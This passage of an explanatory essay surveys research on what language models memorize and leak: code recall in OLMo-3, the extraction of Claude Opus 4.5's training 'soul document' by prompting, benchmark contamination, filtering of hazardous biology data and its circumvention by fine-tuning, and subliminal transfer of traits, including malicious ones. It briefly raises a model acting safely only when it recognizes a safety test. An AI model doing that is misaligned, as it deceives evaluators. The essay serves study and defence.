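In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with a different structure, but it gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's function matched on none. A model can't work out arbitrary values for cities from general programming skill, so this is strong evidence that OLMo-3-32B retained content.

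The rate for OLMo-3-32B was between 1.0% and 3.4%, depending on the dataset and programming language. It was lower for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.3% to 0.5% for two older models. Textual comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. Two thirds of the functions that textual comparison flagged didn't behave like the originals, often because the shared text was boilerplate.

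The reference model makes this study better controlled than the one on alignment data, but the control is imperfect. For OLMo-3, the reference was an earlier version of the same model, from before the final stretch of pre-training. The later version had been trained on much more code besides the tested functions, so some of its successes may reflect better programming rather than memorization, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison could also understate memorization, because the earlier version had already been trained on some of the functions. Testing both versions on comparable functions that neither was trained on would show how much the extra training helps in general.

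Functions that leaked in this way had an average of 83 similar functions in the training data, with much the same meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for other functions. Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend removing duplicates by meaning as well as by text. It is also less clear that *memorized* is the right word for these cases, because if 83 other functions encode much the same logic, that logic is largely form and may not be much of a secret. The risk is greater when all the similar functions come from one company's own code, because the logic is then common in the training data but unknown outside the company.

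### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, Richard Weiss published a text from Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, on the forum LessWrong. Weiss had asked the model for its system message, the instructions a company places before a conversation. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, the model listed several supposed documents, including one called "soul_overview". When Weiss requested it, the model produced an 11,000-word guide to its character and values.

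Models often invent such documents, so Weiss checked whether the output was consistent. Weiss reported getting identical text in ten attempts, and Reddit users obtained matching passages. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Weiss reconstructed the full text by combining outputs from several instances of the model. Weiss concluded that the text was stored in the model's parameters, not in a hidden prompt.

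With greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, whether it is recalling a text or inventing one, so identical outputs are weaker evidence of recall than they seem. Agreement between people using different prompts is better evidence. The best evidence came from Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who confirmed that the company had used a real document in supervised training. She said the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

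Prediction alone can't account for a faithful copy of that length. Even the most predictable 50-token stretches of the unseen novels that Cooper's team tested had at least 70 bits of surprise. A text of 11,000 words has roughly 300 such stretches, or more than 20,000 bits at that rate. A newer model might predict this kind of prose much better, but not well enough to reproduce the text without having seen it.

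Such a document is meant to teach general behaviour, but the model seems to have retained its wording too. The case doesn't show which kind of training caused this. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said it uses the text at several stages of training. Claude also writes synthetic training data from it, including data meant to help the model learn the constitution itself. If Anthropic used the earlier document in the same way, its phrases would have appeared many times in training, and the experiments with planted secrets suggest that the model would then memorize them. This is an extrapolation, because Anthropic hasn't said how often the document appeared.

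The leak did little lasting harm to confidentiality, since Askell said Anthropic had intended to release the full text. But a company that wanted to keep such a document secret couldn't rely on leaving it out of the system prompt. The published version can't be used to check Weiss's recovered text exactly. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the published version at over 35,000 tokens, more than twice the likely length of the recovered text.

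### Private conversations

Developers learn from conversations with users what people ask and which answers help. A model can learn both without retaining anyone's name, illness or employer. The sensitive content often includes details that identify someone indirectly, such as an unusual family dispute.

How much a model retains depends on how developers use the conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) found that models memorized less of the data used this way than when they trained on it directly. One reason may be that a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, whereas direct training shows the model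 every word. But models mostly kept what they had already memorized in an earlier round of fine-tuning. The word-for-word questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero show that models can also memorize text during reinforcement learning.

The findings on personal data suggest that developers can replace names and numbers with consistent surrogates, check replies as well as users' messages for missed personal details, and choose the user as the privacy unit if they train with differential privacy. They should also test the finished model on facts that a conversation only implies.

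These recommendations are extrapolations. Pappu and colleagues studied code completion, and most of the other evidence comes from planted records, emails and public web text. Real conversations are longer and more personal, which also makes exposure harder to measure.

### Test questions and canary strings

A test measures a model's ability or safety only if the model hasn't trained on it. Developers call the presence of test material in training data *contamination*. A safety test may present a model with a chance to deceive its user or to help with a crime. A model that has memorized the right responses could pass without being safe in general. A model could also learn the form of safety tests and behave well only when it recognizes one, which may be worse than retaining the tests' content.

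To keep tests out of training data, authors sometimes put a *canary string*, usually a long random identifier, in every file. The string is mainly meant to let developers find and remove the files, unlike the canaries planted to measure memorization. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests published in 2022, includes such a string. The precaution works only if developers remove the files, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data by mistake.

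The string also lets outsiders check for contamination. As with the random identifiers in Hubble's biographies, a model that reproduces the string without help must have been trained on it. That doesn't prove the model was trained on the questions, because web pages about contamination also quote the string. Failing to extract the string is even weaker evidence that the questions weren't in the training data, especially as someone may have copied them to another site without the string.

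A canary string also doesn't catch reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its later training data for *semantic duplicates*, texts whose solution is enough to solve a test question even though the wording differs. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the harder problems from the programming site CodeForces. They then tried the filters that several developers use. The best removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP.

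To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in a test, along with worked solutions from a stronger model, then scored it on both halves. MuSR tests reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
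| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | Not applicable | 65–69% | Not applicable | 48.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP. Fine-tuning raised its scores on both halves of MuSR by about 20 points. The model had learned the form of the test, which helped as much on new questions as on old ones. An auditor who compared only the two halves after training would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that contamination had no effect. The model's score on another test of detective stories stayed flat, which suggests that it hadn't become better at such reasoning in general, but this evidence is weak because the model scored barely above chance on that test throughout.

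The duplicates also had an effect when they made up a more realistic share of the fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models fine-tuned without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, the gap was partly due to the model without duplicates getting worse.

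By contrast, the Hubble models learned particular answers from test questions planted in their pre-training data and hardly improved on new questions. Those planted questions came with only answers, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues supplied reasoning that the model could reuse. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems had an effect more like Hubble's, raising scores by 17 points on the half used for training and 2 points on the other half.

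All these experiments used tests of ability, so it is an extrapolation to say that reworded safety scenarios would inflate safety scores in the same way. A developer can check for this, though. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same domain. For safety, the second test could use scenarios about the same behaviour, written after training ended and in a different style, to show whether the model has learned only the first test.

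### Hazardous material

A useful model should be able to answer ordinary biology questions and recognize a request for help with a weapon, but it shouldn't contain the facts that would make such help effective. Differential privacy doesn't help here, because it protects information that occurs in few places, and dangerous facts may be spread across many scientific papers. Developers therefore try to filter out those texts before training.

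O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. The team measured the effect of filtering with questions about *proxy* knowledge, which is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous.

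The form of this test also helped reveal the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no visible loss of general ability.

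They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and that the main obstacle for an attacker may be collecting good data.

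The filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They could read and use biological text but didn't know the withheld facts. This is close to learning form without content, but it is also a weakness, because anyone who can find the right document can give it to the model. A further method, which disrupts the model's processing of such topics, prevented this. But no defence tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

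O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar with the style of the subject, which helped them guess. A higher score on these questions therefore does not prove that a model has learned dangerous facts.

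Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters out individual tokens instead. It uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tries to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them, much like the tokens that the goldfish loss skips. In the other, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so the model doesn't read them either.

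Filtering individual tokens worked better than filtering whole documents at the largest scale tested, 1.8 billion parameters. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. For the document-filtered model, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model, so a model doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to recognize it.

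Filtering seems to work less well for toxic language. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them, while a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular fact. This hypothesis fits the existing results, but they didn't test it directly.

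Two other approaches train the model on hazardous text but control where the knowledge is stored or when the model uses it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) assigns a subject its own set of parameters, similar to memorization sinks. When used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better trade-off than filtering and held up better when some articles were mislabeled. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts a special token in front of hazardous sentences, so the model learns to answer dangerous questions when the token is present and refuse otherwise. The resulting model kept 93% of the original's score on a general knowledge test.

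The marking method leaves the hazardous content in the model and depends on ordinary users being unable to enter the token. That may be reasonable for a model on a company's own servers. It wouldn't protect a model that people can download, because they can enter any token, as the extraction of alignment data showed.

### Traits and facts that no document contains

All these methods assume that a developer can find the sensitive part of the data by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that training data can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

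More harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while students of an ordinary teacher did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, which suggests that the lists contain no hidden meaning that any reader could learn to decode. A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs on number lists respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the original's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference,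 its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The dot product of the student's update and the teacher's can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher's change, including the fondness for owls, or at worst neither towards it nor away from it. The argument holds only for small steps, but the experiments suggest that the effect survives longer training.

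The follow-up paper *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. So the signal is in the data, but not in the format of the lists or in any fact they contain.

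Developers who replace sensitive data with synthetic text from another model won't find an unwanted trait by checking the text for names and dangerous facts. In these experiments, the teacher passed on broad preferences, not secrets, and there is no evidence that a student could recover a 210-bit key from lists of numbers. If the teacher was trained on private records with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers hidden signals about those records, but not traits the teacher acquired elsewhere.

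Removing explicit statements of a fact from training data may not keep a model from learning it either. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. A few such distances are enough to determine the city's location. Afterwards, the models could often say that the city was Paris, with no examples in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for complicated facts.

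The hidden fact can also be the policy behind a set of training examples. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always favoured the riskier option but never used words such as "risk". The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model may therefore be able to summarize what a company's secret training examples have in common.

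Such a fact is neither clearly form nor clearly content. Each distance reveals little, but together they identify the city. Deleting any one distance changes almost nothing, so by Feldman's measure the model has memorized no single example. Rathi and Radford describe an older case of a model learning from fragments. GPT-2 was trained on English web pages with occasional French phrases, and its developers could still elicit basic French from it.

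Rathi and Radford point out that a model may still learn something about a subject if it reads the sensitive tokens without training on them. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have removed many scattered hints along with the explicit facts, and the filtered models didn't work out what was missing. But those models had 6.9 billion parameters and modest ability, so the results don't show whether a much stronger model could work out withheld facts from the science that a filter leaves in place.
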